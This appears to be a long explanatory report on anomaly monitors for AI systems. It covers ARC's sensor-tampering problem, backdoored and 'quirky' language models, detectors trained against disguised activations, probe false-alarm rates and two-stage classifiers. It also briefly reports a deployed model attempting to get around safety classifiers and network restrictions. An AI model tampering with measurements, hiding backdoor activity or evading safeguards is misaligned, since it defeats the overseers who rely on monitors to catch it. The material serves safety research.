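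A fast monitor could succeed in principle, because the fast model has learned to solve the same problems as the slow one and may contain the information the monitor needs. ARC's rough plan was to find parts of the two models that play the same role. Matolcsi illustrated the difficulty with chess, where the slow model could examine every possible continuation while the fast one picks good moves almost immediately. The two often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching the fast model's activations to parts of the slow model's search.

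Similar problems arise in more realistic cases, where a trusted model might write out long chains of reasoning, search the web or consult people. Explaining why a fast model agrees with it would then require knowing what is on the web and how people tend to answer. Matolcsi concluded that a slow trusted model makes it clear what an anomaly is but doesn't make anomalies much easier to detect.

### A practical version of the two-sensor test

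Researchers can try some of these ideas without a theory of explanation. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets in which several measurements can all be positive even though the desired outcome didn't occur. They call these cases fake positives. In real positives, the measurements are positive because the outcome occurred.

One set consists of short computer programs in which a robber and a protector act on a simulated vault. A language model learns to predict three measurements: the shine of the vault's contents, their hardness, and whether a printed description mentions a diamond. In a fake positive, the vault might hold a rock as hard as a diamond and be altered to give false values for the other two measurements.

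The trusted set contained 5,000 simple programs, none with successful tampering. The untrusted set contained another 20,000 programs, of which 40% were real positives and 10% were fake positives. A detector had access to the measurements for the untrusted programs but not to labels showing which positives were real. Many of the real positives involved actions that never occurred in the trusted programs, so the detector had to accept legitimate new actions as well as detect tampering.

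A technique called exclusion fine-tuning resembles Xu's two-sensor test. The model predicts each measurement separately and also makes a combined prediction of whether all will be positive. In ordinary training, the model can learn to base the combined prediction both on the diamond's presence and on several acts of tampering that happen to occur together.

With exclusion fine-tuning, the separate predictions still learn from every program, but the combined prediction does not learn from untrusted programs in which all the measurements are positive. It sees positive cases only among the trusted programs, where the diamond is always present. The researchers hoped that the model would then connect the combined prediction to the diamond and never learn that separate acts of tampering can add up to the same result. This corresponds to leaving out the joint effect of two sensor errors. (The paper's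 prose describes the exclusion the other way round, but its formula and reasoning fit this version.)

On the vault programs, exclusion fine-tuning and three other techniques separated real from fake positives better than simple baselines did. The paper is inconsistent about how close the four techniques came to a detector trained on the true answers. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly on stories about an AI that must earn a profit and may deceive its auditors. It did worse than the simple baselines on computer functions that pass all their tests but may still be wrong.

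A probe trained to recognise contradictory measurements did better on the stories but was still far from perfect. The probe relies on the same idea as the search for half-finished tampering. The researchers used fixed examples, so no AI was trying to evade the detectors. They expected their techniques to fail seriously in some important cases.

### Whether the difference can always be found

All these methods assume that a monitor can distinguish two mechanisms in a reasonable time. Christiano considered a case from number theory in which this might not be true.

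The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime. It chooses a random smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for some choices of a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice.

**Example – A number that only looks prime**

561 isn't prime, because it equals 3 × 11 × 17. A number n passes for every choice of a if no prime divides it twice and p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. 561 meets both conditions, since its prime factors are all different and 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. A prime n meets them more simply, because its only prime factor is n itself and n − 1 divides n − 1.

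In this analogy, a prime stands for a diamond in the vault, a Carmichael number for a successful hack, and passing the Fermat test for a reassuring picture. An AI that had learned only the Fermat test would give the same result for both kinds of number, and nobody could extract from it a difference it didn't compute. People used the Fermat test for a long time before they found better tests, and it is unclear how a developer could derive a better test automatically from the weaker one.

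Christiano knew of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and no efficient way to tell them apart is known. Still, he gave only about a 20% chance that a precise version of the general claim, that such mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. According to the Alignment Research Center post, if the claim fails, interpretability methods that try to read the difference from the model's internals would fail too, because there would be no efficient way to recognise tampering.

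Developers could try to make the sensors so secure that tampering is harder than doing the task honestly. The monitor would no longer need to judge whether a new plan is legitimate. But Christiano found it frightening to imagine a world in which only physical defences stop the most capable AI systems from tampering.

### ARC's position in 2026

In his 2023 interview with Filan, Xu said the most likely outcome was that none of this would work. If it did work, he expected it to solve the out-of-distribution problem as well as the in-distribution one. Christiano had already mostly set aside the two-sensor construction in 2022, until ARC had a better idea of what an explanation is.

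By 2026, ARC had instead built its plans around estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the structure a model acquires in training. In the overview quoted earlier, an ARC researcher lists five ingredients of the overall plan and marks only mechanistic anomaly detection as optional.

The researcher, who speaks only for himself, still thinks the method could prevent both scheming and faking good results if it worked. But it still lacks a precise conjecture, and he writes that he "can't even begin to articulate" how it would work. He doubts anyone else at ARC can either. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but for now they are mostly trying to explain why models perform well in training.

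## What experiments have found on unfamiliar inputs

While ARC's theory of explanation is unfinished, other researchers have tested simpler monitors, mostly on models they trained to misbehave. In some of these experiments, the legitimate test inputs also differ from the trusted set, much as they would in deployment. However, most results are AUROCs, which don't show how many legitimate inputs a monitor would flag.

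### What an AUROC leaves out

AUROC measures how well anomaly scores separate anomalous test cases from normal ones, but a developer sets the alarm threshold using the trusted set. If the normal test cases are harder than the trusted ones, their anomaly scores may be higher. If the scores of the anomalous cases rise by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, while the false alarm rate can rise from 1% to nearly 100%.

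**Example – An AUROC of 0.95 with 75% false alarms**

A developer fits a monitor to easy questions and tests it on hard ones. In each group, the scores follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for easy trusted questions, 3 for hard questions that the model answers legitimately, and 5.33 for hard questions on which it misbehaves. The AUROC is

Φ((5.33 − 3)/√2) ≈ 0.95

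where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The √2 is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent scores.

The developer sets the threshold at 2.33 for a false alarm rate of 1% on easy questions. This threshold is 0.67 standard deviations below the mean for hard legitimate questions, so the monitor flags about 75% of them.

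If hard questions didn't raise the scores, the three means would be 0, 0 and 2.33. The AUROC would still be 0.95, but the false alarm rate on hard questions would be 1%.

The developer could instead set the threshold on hard questions.

| Threshold for 1% false alarms on | Easy legitimate questions flagged | Hard legitimate questions flagged | Hard anomalous questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions (2.33) | 1% | 75% | 99.9% |
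| Hard questions (5.33) | Almost none | 1% | 50% |

This brings the false alarms back to 1%, but the monitor then misses half of the misbehaviour. Doing this also requires hard questions on which people can confirm that the model behaved properly, and if people could easily do that, they would need the monitor less.

### Language models with two ways of answering

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a test with this kind of shift. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which produced 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob.

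Bob follows a different rule in each set. In the addition set, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. When he has to decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he checks only for words such as "not" and "nobody". Some of these rules often give the right answer, so a monitor can't rely on the answer being wrong.

The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter. An addition question, for example, counts as harder if the smaller of its two numbers is larger. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe to predict Alice's answers. They fitted a Gaussian to the probes' combined outputs and used the Mahalanobis distance as the anomaly score. They then tested whether this score separated Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. Alice's hard questions were the unfamiliar but legitimate inputs.

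The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. Detection was nearly perfect on almost all the sets where the model had learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently. It was weaker on the others, which concerned capital cities, authors and science.

Mallen and colleagues did not choose a threshold or report a false alarm rate. They explained in a footnote that using AUROC avoids an arbitrary choice of threshold. They added that the choice may be difficult when a monitor trained on easy truthful answers should also accept hard ones, as in the example above.

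#### Unfamiliar names as well as harder questions

A monitor could pass this test just by reading the name in the prompt, so in a follow-up with the language model Mistral 7B, EleutherAI added the extra names described earlier. The trusted set used four "Alice-like" names, and the test used twelve others and twelve "Bob-like" names. A good monitor now had to accept new names as well as harder questions.

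The original method became noticeably less accurate, which was somewhat surprising because a probe trained to predict answers should ignore names. Among monitors fitted only to trusted data, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had the best average AUROC, 0.87.

The results behind that average vary widely. EleutherAI excluded two sets because the model had not learned the faulty rule well enough. On seven of the remaining ten, the AUROC was at least 0.988, which implies an average of about 0.6 or less on the other three. Those three concerned science, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence implies another.

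A different method reached an average of 0.94 by also using unlabelled test data. It looks for directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. Bob's questions made up much of the test data, so their effect on the activations was easy to find. In deployment, where harm is rare, a popular new tool or language would probably affect the activations more than harmful inputs would.

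EleutherAI also plotted the activations for questions about whether a city's population exceeds a given number. In a middle layer, the direction of greatest variation separated Bob's questions from Alice's. The second direction separated Alice's hard questions from the easy ones in the trusted set, perhaps because it represents city size and the hard questions are about smaller cities. The activations therefore reflected both the misbehaviour and the harmless change in difficulty. A Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in both directions, so the harmless change can raise the score even though the AUROC is close to 1.

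#### No detector worked everywhere

Johnston and colleagues extended the comparison to a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and to more kinds of detector. No detector was effective across all models and tasks. The table gives the average and best AUROC of the detectors fitted only to trusted data, on four sets where both models had learned Bob's rule.

| Questions | Average on Mistral | Average on Llama | Best on Mistral | Best on Llama |
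|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The results for city populations should worry a developer most. Detection was nearly perfect on Mistral and close to chance on Llama, even though the questions and the faulty rule were the same for both models. A developer who tested a monitor on Mistral would have had no warning that it would fail on Llama. Detection on Llama was also near chance on three other sets, but those results are weak evidence about the detectors because Llama had not learned to answer differently for Bob.

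The opposite happened with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Mistral never properly learned Bob's rule for this task, but the best detector still separated his questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.999. The detector must have responded to some difference other than the intended misbehaviour. If a deployed model treated two groups of customers alike and a monitor flagged one group because of such a difference, all those alarms would be false.

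On the science questions, which had the extreme shift in correct answers described earlier, some AUROCs for Mistral were well below 0.5. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, reached only 0.384 at one layer. In these cases, Alice's legitimate answers tended to look more anomalous than Bob's, so raising the threshold would tend to remove correct alarms faster than false ones.

More encouragingly, detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer as when they would give different ones. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.828 when the answers matched and 0.790 when they differed. The monitor could therefore often detect the faulty rule even when it produced a correct answer, which a check on outputs can't do.

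Requiring several detectors to agree may not reduce false alarms much. Across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the count of new features in a sparse autoencoder. Johnston and colleagues concluded that most detectors based on activations make the same distinctions. The correlation with a detector based on the effects of attention heads was lower, at 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of information did not improve detection.

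They reported AUROCs but not false alarm rates. They think these methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests. They also noted that detection was worse on Llama, the more capable model, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

### Comparing what outputs depend on

Another weakness of all the activation-based detectors is that someone can train a model to misbehave while keeping its activations normal. Keenan and colleagues (ICML 2026) instead measure whether a new output depends on the same parameters as the outputs on trusted inputs.

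The method repeatedly makes small random changes to the model's parameters, while keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it records the model's loss on every trusted input and on the new input. The loss is low when the model considers a given answer likely. For the new input, that answer is the one the unchanged model gave, so nobody has to know the correct one. The score is

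score(x) = average over trusted inputs z of Corr(loss on z, loss on x)

and a *low* score suggests an anomaly.

**Example – Two reasons to answer "airplane"**

An image classifier recognises airplanes partly by their wings. A small change to the classifier that damages its wing detector raises the loss on all ordinary photographs of airplanes, so their losses are correlated. If the classifier labels a picture "airplane" because of a checkerboard hidden in it, the same change has little effect on the loss for that picture. A different change may damage the checkerboard detector and leave the ordinary photographs unaffected.

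Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A backdoor has to work without harming ordinary performance, so it should mostly use "flat" directions, in which the parameters can change with little effect on trusted inputs. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters and found that 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the parameters on ordinary images, compared with 1,605 on images with the backdoor trigger.

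The same reasoning seems to apply to any legitimate skill that the trusted inputs don't require. If the trusted set contains no chess, changing the parameters that matter only for chess will not affect the loss on that set. An AI that plays chess for the first time to save the diamond may therefore produce the same low correlation as a backdoor.

#### What the defence score measures

The main test used image classifiers with backdoors, in 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets. The best version that judges each image as it arrives achieved an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. The rating is

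(1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images) / 2

with an increase in either rate counted as a fall of zero. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When a monitor rejects a clean image that the classifier had labelled correctly, this counts as a loss of accuracy, so the rating does take false alarms into account.

**Example – Two monitors with a rating of 0.93**

Suppose an attack always succeeds without a defence. One monitor blocks every attack but rejects 14% of clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Its rating is (1 + 1 − 0.14)/2 = 0.93. Another monitor blocks 86% of attacks and rejects no clean images, so it gets the same rating, (1 + 0.86 − 0)/2 = 0.93.

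If one image in 10,000 contains an attack, the first monitor raises about 1,400 false alarms for each correct one. The second raises none.

A developer therefore can't use the rating to estimate how often a monitor will interrupt legitimate use. To compare the methods fairly, Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave each monitor its highest rating, which a developer can't do without labelled examples of the attack. The clean test images came from the same source as the trusted ones, so the test included no legitimate inputs of an unfamiliar kind.

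The new method's advantage also depended on how many of the training images contained the backdoor trigger. The ratings above are for classifiers trained with the trigger in 5% of images. When 0.1% of images contained it, the new method's rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative.

#### Results on language models

The results for language models are more striking. The researchers trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, to respond with a hostile sentence under certain conditions. In one version, the trigger was a tag indicating deployment. In another, it was a user biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In a third, the researchers used the tag again but also trained the model to keep its activations normal when the tag appeared. The table compares AUROCs, with the first row measured after the longest training.

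| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best other detector based on activations | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Deployment tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The method took about 12 seconds for each input to Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the other detectors, and about 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B.

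Each of these tests used 313 clean inputs from the same source as the trusted ones, so the smallest nonzero false alarm rate it could measure was 1/313, or about 0.3%. Even if a threshold caught every trigger and flagged none of the clean inputs, the result would show only, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate on familiar inputs is below about 1%.

Keenan and colleagues also tried their method on a quirky arithmetic model, and it perfectly separated Alice's questions from Bob's. However, the test questions were as easy as the trusted ones, and the method could use all of them at once, so this result can't show whether the method would accept Alice's answers to harder questions.

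#### Harmless novelty as a target

The clearest evidence about unfamiliar inputs comes from experiments designed to detect them. Researchers showed pictures of house numbers to a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. When they grouped images by the correlation of their losses, the house numbers formed separate clusters, far from the ordinary images.

In a standard test of out-of-distribution detection, a modified version of the method separated familiar images from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.904. If both groups' scores were Gaussian with the same spread, a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar images would flag about 32% of the unfamiliar ones. This is only a rough guide, because the real distributions may have other shapes.

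An alarm on a house number is useful for this classifier because none of its ten labels would be correct. In a general-purpose model, the same sensitivity would cause false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs.

The separate clusters may still help reviewers. Ordinary images, images with a trigger and unfamiliar images formed separate clusters, and so did the triggers of two backdoors in one language model. If harmless requests for a new tool also formed a cluster, reviewers might be able to check a few of them and treat the rest the same way. But the method does not indicate which cluster is harmful, and the researchers did not test it for this purpose.

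In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the trusted images, so that clean test images no longer matched them exactly. With the most noise, the AUROC of one version of the method fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while another version stayed at about 0.985. The versions differ only in how they combine the correlations, with the first finding the class of trusted images that best matches the new image and the second averaging over all trusted images. A small design choice can therefore determine how much a harmless difference degrades a monitor, and a developer who tested only on matching data wouldn't see this effect.

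### Probes on longer texts

More direct evidence on false alarms comes from probes trained to detect requests that could help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports how often these probes flagged legitimate inputs that differed from those used to set the threshold. The results apply only indirectly to anomaly monitors, because the probes classified the user's request rather than detecting whether the model was working in a new way.

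The researchers trained the probes and set their thresholds on separate sets of short texts. They then tested the probes on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words), in which ordinary coding requests appeared beside the contents of several software projects. The harmless requests were the same kind as before, but the text around them was much longer.

| How the probe combines its scores for each token | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
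|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole text | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Weighted average over the whole text | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |

The probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged long prompts 73 times as often as short ones. A developer who tested only on short prompts would have had little reason to prefer one of these probes to another.

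A probe that averages its scores over a long text misses nearly all attacks, because the average dilutes a short harmful request. Its false alarm rate is low only because it rarely raises an alarm. A probe that uses the maximum score raises too many false alarms on long texts, because every additional token is another chance to exceed the threshold.

**Example – More chances for a false alarm**

A probe flags a text if any passage scores above the threshold, and it flags 1% of harmless short texts. A text 90 times as long contains 90 such short texts. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%.

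No passage in the long text is unusual, and the model doesn't need a new mechanism to read it.

The last probe in the table averages over a few tokens at a time and takes the highest average. It stayed close to its original false alarm rate and still caught most long attacks, so a better design can prevent at least some false alarms without any examples of the new inputs. Training a probe on long texts also worked. That probe flagged 1.17% of long ordinary prompts and missed 1.34% of long attacks, but its training cost 22 times as much. Both remedies depend on knowing that texts will get longer.

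The 1.23% figure is probably a little optimistic because the researchers selected this probe after comparing the test results of many designs, although they fixed the threshold beforehand. Other designs with similar results on short texts did much worse.

#### Requests that resemble attacks

The researchers also tested harmless questions about security, such as a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of these questions, nearly ten times its rate on short ordinary prompts, and 11.48% of harmless conversations that discussed security over several turns.

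These rates partly reflect the researchers' choice, when setting the thresholds, to give a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a harmless security question. As a result, people who work in or study computer security face the same kind of uneven treatment described earlier for requests in Welsh.

The rate for conversations is also uncertain. All the published rates for that test are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the probe flagged seven of only 61 conversations. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 22%.

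Monitors that read the text instead of the activations had similar difficulties. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to detect attacks, flagged only 0.7% of the long ordinary prompts, but 14.09% of the harmless security questions and 19.67% of the conversations. The selected probe flagged fewer in both of the last two groups.

### The missing experiment

The quirky-model studies tested detectors on harder legitimate inputs but set no thresholds. Keenan and colleagues' tests of language models neither set thresholds nor changed the legitimate inputs. The Gemini study did both, but its probes were trained on examples of harm. Roger and colleagues' vault programs include many legitimate actions that are absent from the trusted set, but the researchers too judged detectors by AUROC, which does not use a fixed threshold. Gao's activation monitors for agents used thresholds fixed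 in advance and had false alarm rates nearly twice the 10% target, but those tests did not compare different kinds of harmless novelty.

A more informative experiment would fit an anomaly monitor to a trusted set, set its threshold on separate trusted inputs, and then count the alarms on several kinds of legitimate but unfamiliar inputs, such as those suggested by the earlier table of common changes. It should report a separate rate for each kind to show which changes cause false alarms, because an average would depend on how many examples of each kind the researchers included.

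Researchers could begin with data they already have. EleutherAI set aside a second group of Alice's easy questions that match the trusted ones but don't overlap with them. Researchers could use this group as a calibration set to fix the threshold, then measure the share of Alice's hard questions that score above it. That share would be the false alarm rate, which the published AUROCs leave out.

Such a test needs only 299 independent examples of each kind of novelty. By the calculation given earlier, if the monitor raises no alarm on any of them, that shows with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate for that kind is below 1%. The researchers would also have to report how much misbehaviour the monitor catches at the same threshold, ideally in the same unfamiliar situations. Otherwise a monitor could pass by almost never raising an alarm, like the Gemini probe that averaged over the whole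 text.

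## What to do with a flagged input, and what false alarms cost

Even a monitor that passed such a test could raise too many alarms in use. Suppose a service handles ten million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags about 10,000 legitimate sessions a day. Even if it catches all ten harmful ones, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

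Whether 10,000 false alarms a day are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. Investigating that many sessions would take a large staff, but giving that many users a slightly worse answer might be a reasonable tradeoff for safety.

### How low the rate must be for human review

The table shows how different false alarm rates affect the same service, assuming that the monitor catches all ten harmful sessions and that a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alarm (48 alarms in an eight-hour day).

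| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 2,100 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 210 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | About 21 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 1 in 11 | 3 |
| One in a million | 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 |

At a rate of 0.1%, each reviewer would see a real case about once every 21 working days, and might by then have got used to dismissing alarms. Review becomes practical for a small team at about 0.001%.

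In general, let π be the share of sessions that are harmful, s the share of those that the monitor catches, and α the false alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)α)

If harm is rare, then for half of all alarms to be real, the false alarm rate α must be about as low as πs, the share of all inputs that are harmful and caught by the monitor.

Developers seldom know the rate of harm, but some have published estimates for particular kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic monitored its internal use of its model Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. If such behaviour occurred in 0.01% of completions, at most one in 11 alarms from a monitor with a 0.1% false alarm rate would be correct. Anthropic's figure covers only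 what its monitoring caught, so the true rate could be higher.

A low false-alarm rate is also hard to maintain. If 1% of sessions start using a new tool, as in the calendar example, and the monitor flags them all, the service is back to 100,000 false alarms a day.

### A cheap monitor followed by a costlier one

Developers can reduce the number of alarms that reach people by using two monitors in sequence. The first screens every input using little compute, and the second uses more compute to examine only the inputs that the first flags. Since an alarm from the first monitor only leads to a check by the second, developers can set the first monitor's threshold low and tolerate many false alarms from it.

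*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores the model's activations during every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier, a language model that scores the user's request and the reply together. The system combines the two scores and flags 0.05% of queries. At ten million queries a day, the second stage would examine about 550,000 and the system would flag about 5,000.

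**Example – The cost of two stages**

Suppose the second-stage classifier costs 1 unit per exchange. In an earlier version of the system, the first stage was a language model about a third as large, which passed on about 10% of traffic. The average cost per exchange was

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. A probe costs almost nothing, so with 5.5% of traffic going to the second stage, the average cost falls to about 0.055 units, which agrees with the roughly eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

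*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* also pairs a probe with a language model. The probe passes on inputs that score between two thresholds, so developers can control spending by moving the thresholds closer together or further apart. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, the probe passes on about 8% of traffic, and the combination works better than the language model alone.

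The second stage is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted attacks, the probe agreed less closely with a language-model classifier than two such classifiers agreed with each other. But Johnston and colleagues found that most activation-based novelty scores make the same distinctions, so a second novelty score would probably repeat the first one's false alarms. The second stage also can't recover harmful cases that the first has missed. If the first catches 95% of harmful cases and the second recognises 90% of those, the system catches about 86% overall.

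For an anomaly monitor, the second stage therefore has to judge whether the behaviour is harmful, not whether it is new. A language model can usually identify a calendar request as innocent. But in the vault, a language model given only a reassuring picture would clear the tampering along with the honest defence. Using two stages can reduce the work of review, but the monitor still has to be able to recognise harm.

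### Responses to an alarm

A developer can respond to an alarm in several ways, which differ in their downsides when the alarm is false and in what they require to work.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Staff time, delay and some loss of privacy | The action can wait, and reviewers can recognise harm |
| Refusal | The user gets no help | Doing nothing is safe |
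| Handing over to a weaker model | The user gets a worse answer | The weaker model can do the task but not the harm |
| Pausing the system | Every user loses the service | The system can stop without causing damage |
| Retraining on the case | The cost of training, and perhaps the loss of a legitimate skill | People know the right answer, and the model learns the intended lesson from it |

A cheap response can be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real. If responding fully prevents the harm, it is worthwhile on average when

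p × (harm prevented) > (1 − p) × (cost of interrupting a legitimate user)

If one alarm in 1,000 is real, interrupting on every alarm is worthwhile only if the harm prevented in the average real case is more than 999 times the cost of an interruption. That threshold is $999 for a handover that costs the user one dollar in lost quality, and about a billion dollars for a pause that costs other users a million.

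#### Handing over to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When the classifiers flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user receives a notice. Anthropic argued that this is "a far better experience than an outright refusal". The fallback also let the company release the model before making the classifiers more precise.

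Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 to give worse answers, without telling the user, when a request appeared to involve developing advanced language models. After widespread criticism, the company switched to the visible handover. Willison (2026) reproduces its explanation that invisible safeguards could be targeted more narrowly and cause very few false alarms, but that this had been the wrong trade-off. A user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't rephrase the request, try another model or report the mistake, and without those reports the developer has less evidence about its false alarm rate.

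Handing a flagged input to a weaker model suits cases in which the danger comes from what a user could do with a very capable model. It is less suitable when the situation itself is difficult, because the weaker model may not cope. For example, it may lose if the devil challenges the AI to a game of chess for the diamond.

#### Reviewing and retraining

Human review can reduce privacy even for users whose requests never cause an alarm. For Fable 5 and similarly capable models, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect complex attacks and identify false alarms. It says it logs every time a person accesses the data and deletes the data after that period in almost all cases.

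If reviewers mistake a legitimate flagged case for sabotage, retraining teaches the model to avoid something it did correctly. The model might then refuse similar legitimate work, even when the monitor raises no alarm. If reviewers recognize that the case was legitimate, the developer can add it to the trusted set instead.

### The case for flagging everything unfamiliar

If false alarms cause little enough trouble, a developer may not need the monitor to separate harmless unfamiliar inputs from harmful ones. The monitor can flag every unfamiliar input and leave the judgement to a slower, more careful process.

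Human review of flagged inputs works best when people can judge any single case with enough effort but can't put that much effort into every input. They could build a trusted set so broad that legitimate inputs rarely fall outside it. The monitor would flag anything outside the set, including rare catastrophic failures, leaving few enough cases for reviewers to examine each one thoroughly.

In ARC's original proposal, Christiano accepts a version of this argument for catching a model that starts acting against its developers, but not for the vault. If the monitor flags that behavior, the developers can shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

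The argument depends on how much a trusted set can cover. In the worst case with a thousand kinds of request, bringing the expected false alarm rate down to 0.001% takes about 37 million trusted samples. At ten minutes per sample, checking them all would take 100 reviewers about 30 years. Developers would therefore need a less laborious way to establish trust, or would have to hope that the requests fall into fewer kinds.

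Christiano also describes two situations in which shutting down and retraining would not be enough. In the first, even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe. For example, if an AI is balancing a power grid during a storm, switching it off may cause the blackout the operators want to prevent. A developer could prepare a simpler backup, but it would also have to cope with the storm.

People may also have no adequate way to supervise a case even after the monitor has flagged it. In Matolcsi's example of a battle between nanobots, an alarm prompts reviewers to look closely, but they may not understand what they see. They may approve sabotage if they approve every case they can't judge, but rejecting all such cases would prevent the AI from using any defence that people don't understand. Christiano concludes that developers would need another mechanism in these situations.

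#### Alarms in an emergency

Both problems are likely to be worst in a new kind of emergency. Legitimate actions are more likely to raise alarms because the situation is unfamiliar, and delay does more damage than usual. Many people may also need help at the same time.

**Example – The day after an earthquake**

A city's emergency services use an AI assistant that handles a million requests a day. Its monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.01%, which produces 100 false alarms a day, and three reviewers can easily deal with them.

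After an earthquake, a fifth of the requests concern situations new to the assistant, and the monitor flags half of them, raising 100,000 false alarms in one day. The three reviewers can each check 48 a day, so they would need almost 700 days to review them all.

An average cost per false alarm can hide this risk. Suppose an interruption costs $1 on an ordinary day, but one false alarm in 1,000 occurs during an emergency and costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,000, nearly all of it from the emergencies. A developer who estimated the average from ordinary days alone would underestimate it by a factor of about a thousand.

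Switching the monitor off in an emergency doesn't solve the problem either, because another AI might use the distraction to start a rebellion, as in Xu's meteor example. A developer could let the AI continue with actions that people can reverse and hold the rest for review. The developer would have to make that choice beforehand, for situations that nobody has yet seen.

### Rates reported for deployed monitors

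Developers have published some figures for monitors in real use. The monitors in the table are designed to detect particular kinds of harm, not novelty, so their rates are only a rough guide to what an anomaly monitor might achieve. Anthropic measured the first three figures itself, and the last follows from tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models.

| Monitor | What it looks for | Measured on | Result |
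|---|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Requests related to weapons | Traffic from Claude users | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | Requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 | 0.05% of queries flagged |
| Fable 5 safeguards, June 2026 | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and copying of the model | Early user sessions | Under 5% of sessions flagged |
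| Fable 5 safeguards, June 2026 | The same | Graduate-level science questions | At least 37% of questions flagged |

The second system is the two-stage one with a probe on activations. Its 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without affecting the replies. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls this figure a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as a share of all queries, including any that were harmful. The false alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.05%.

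Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%. The drop was about a third in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, where their version of the earlier design refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more compute.

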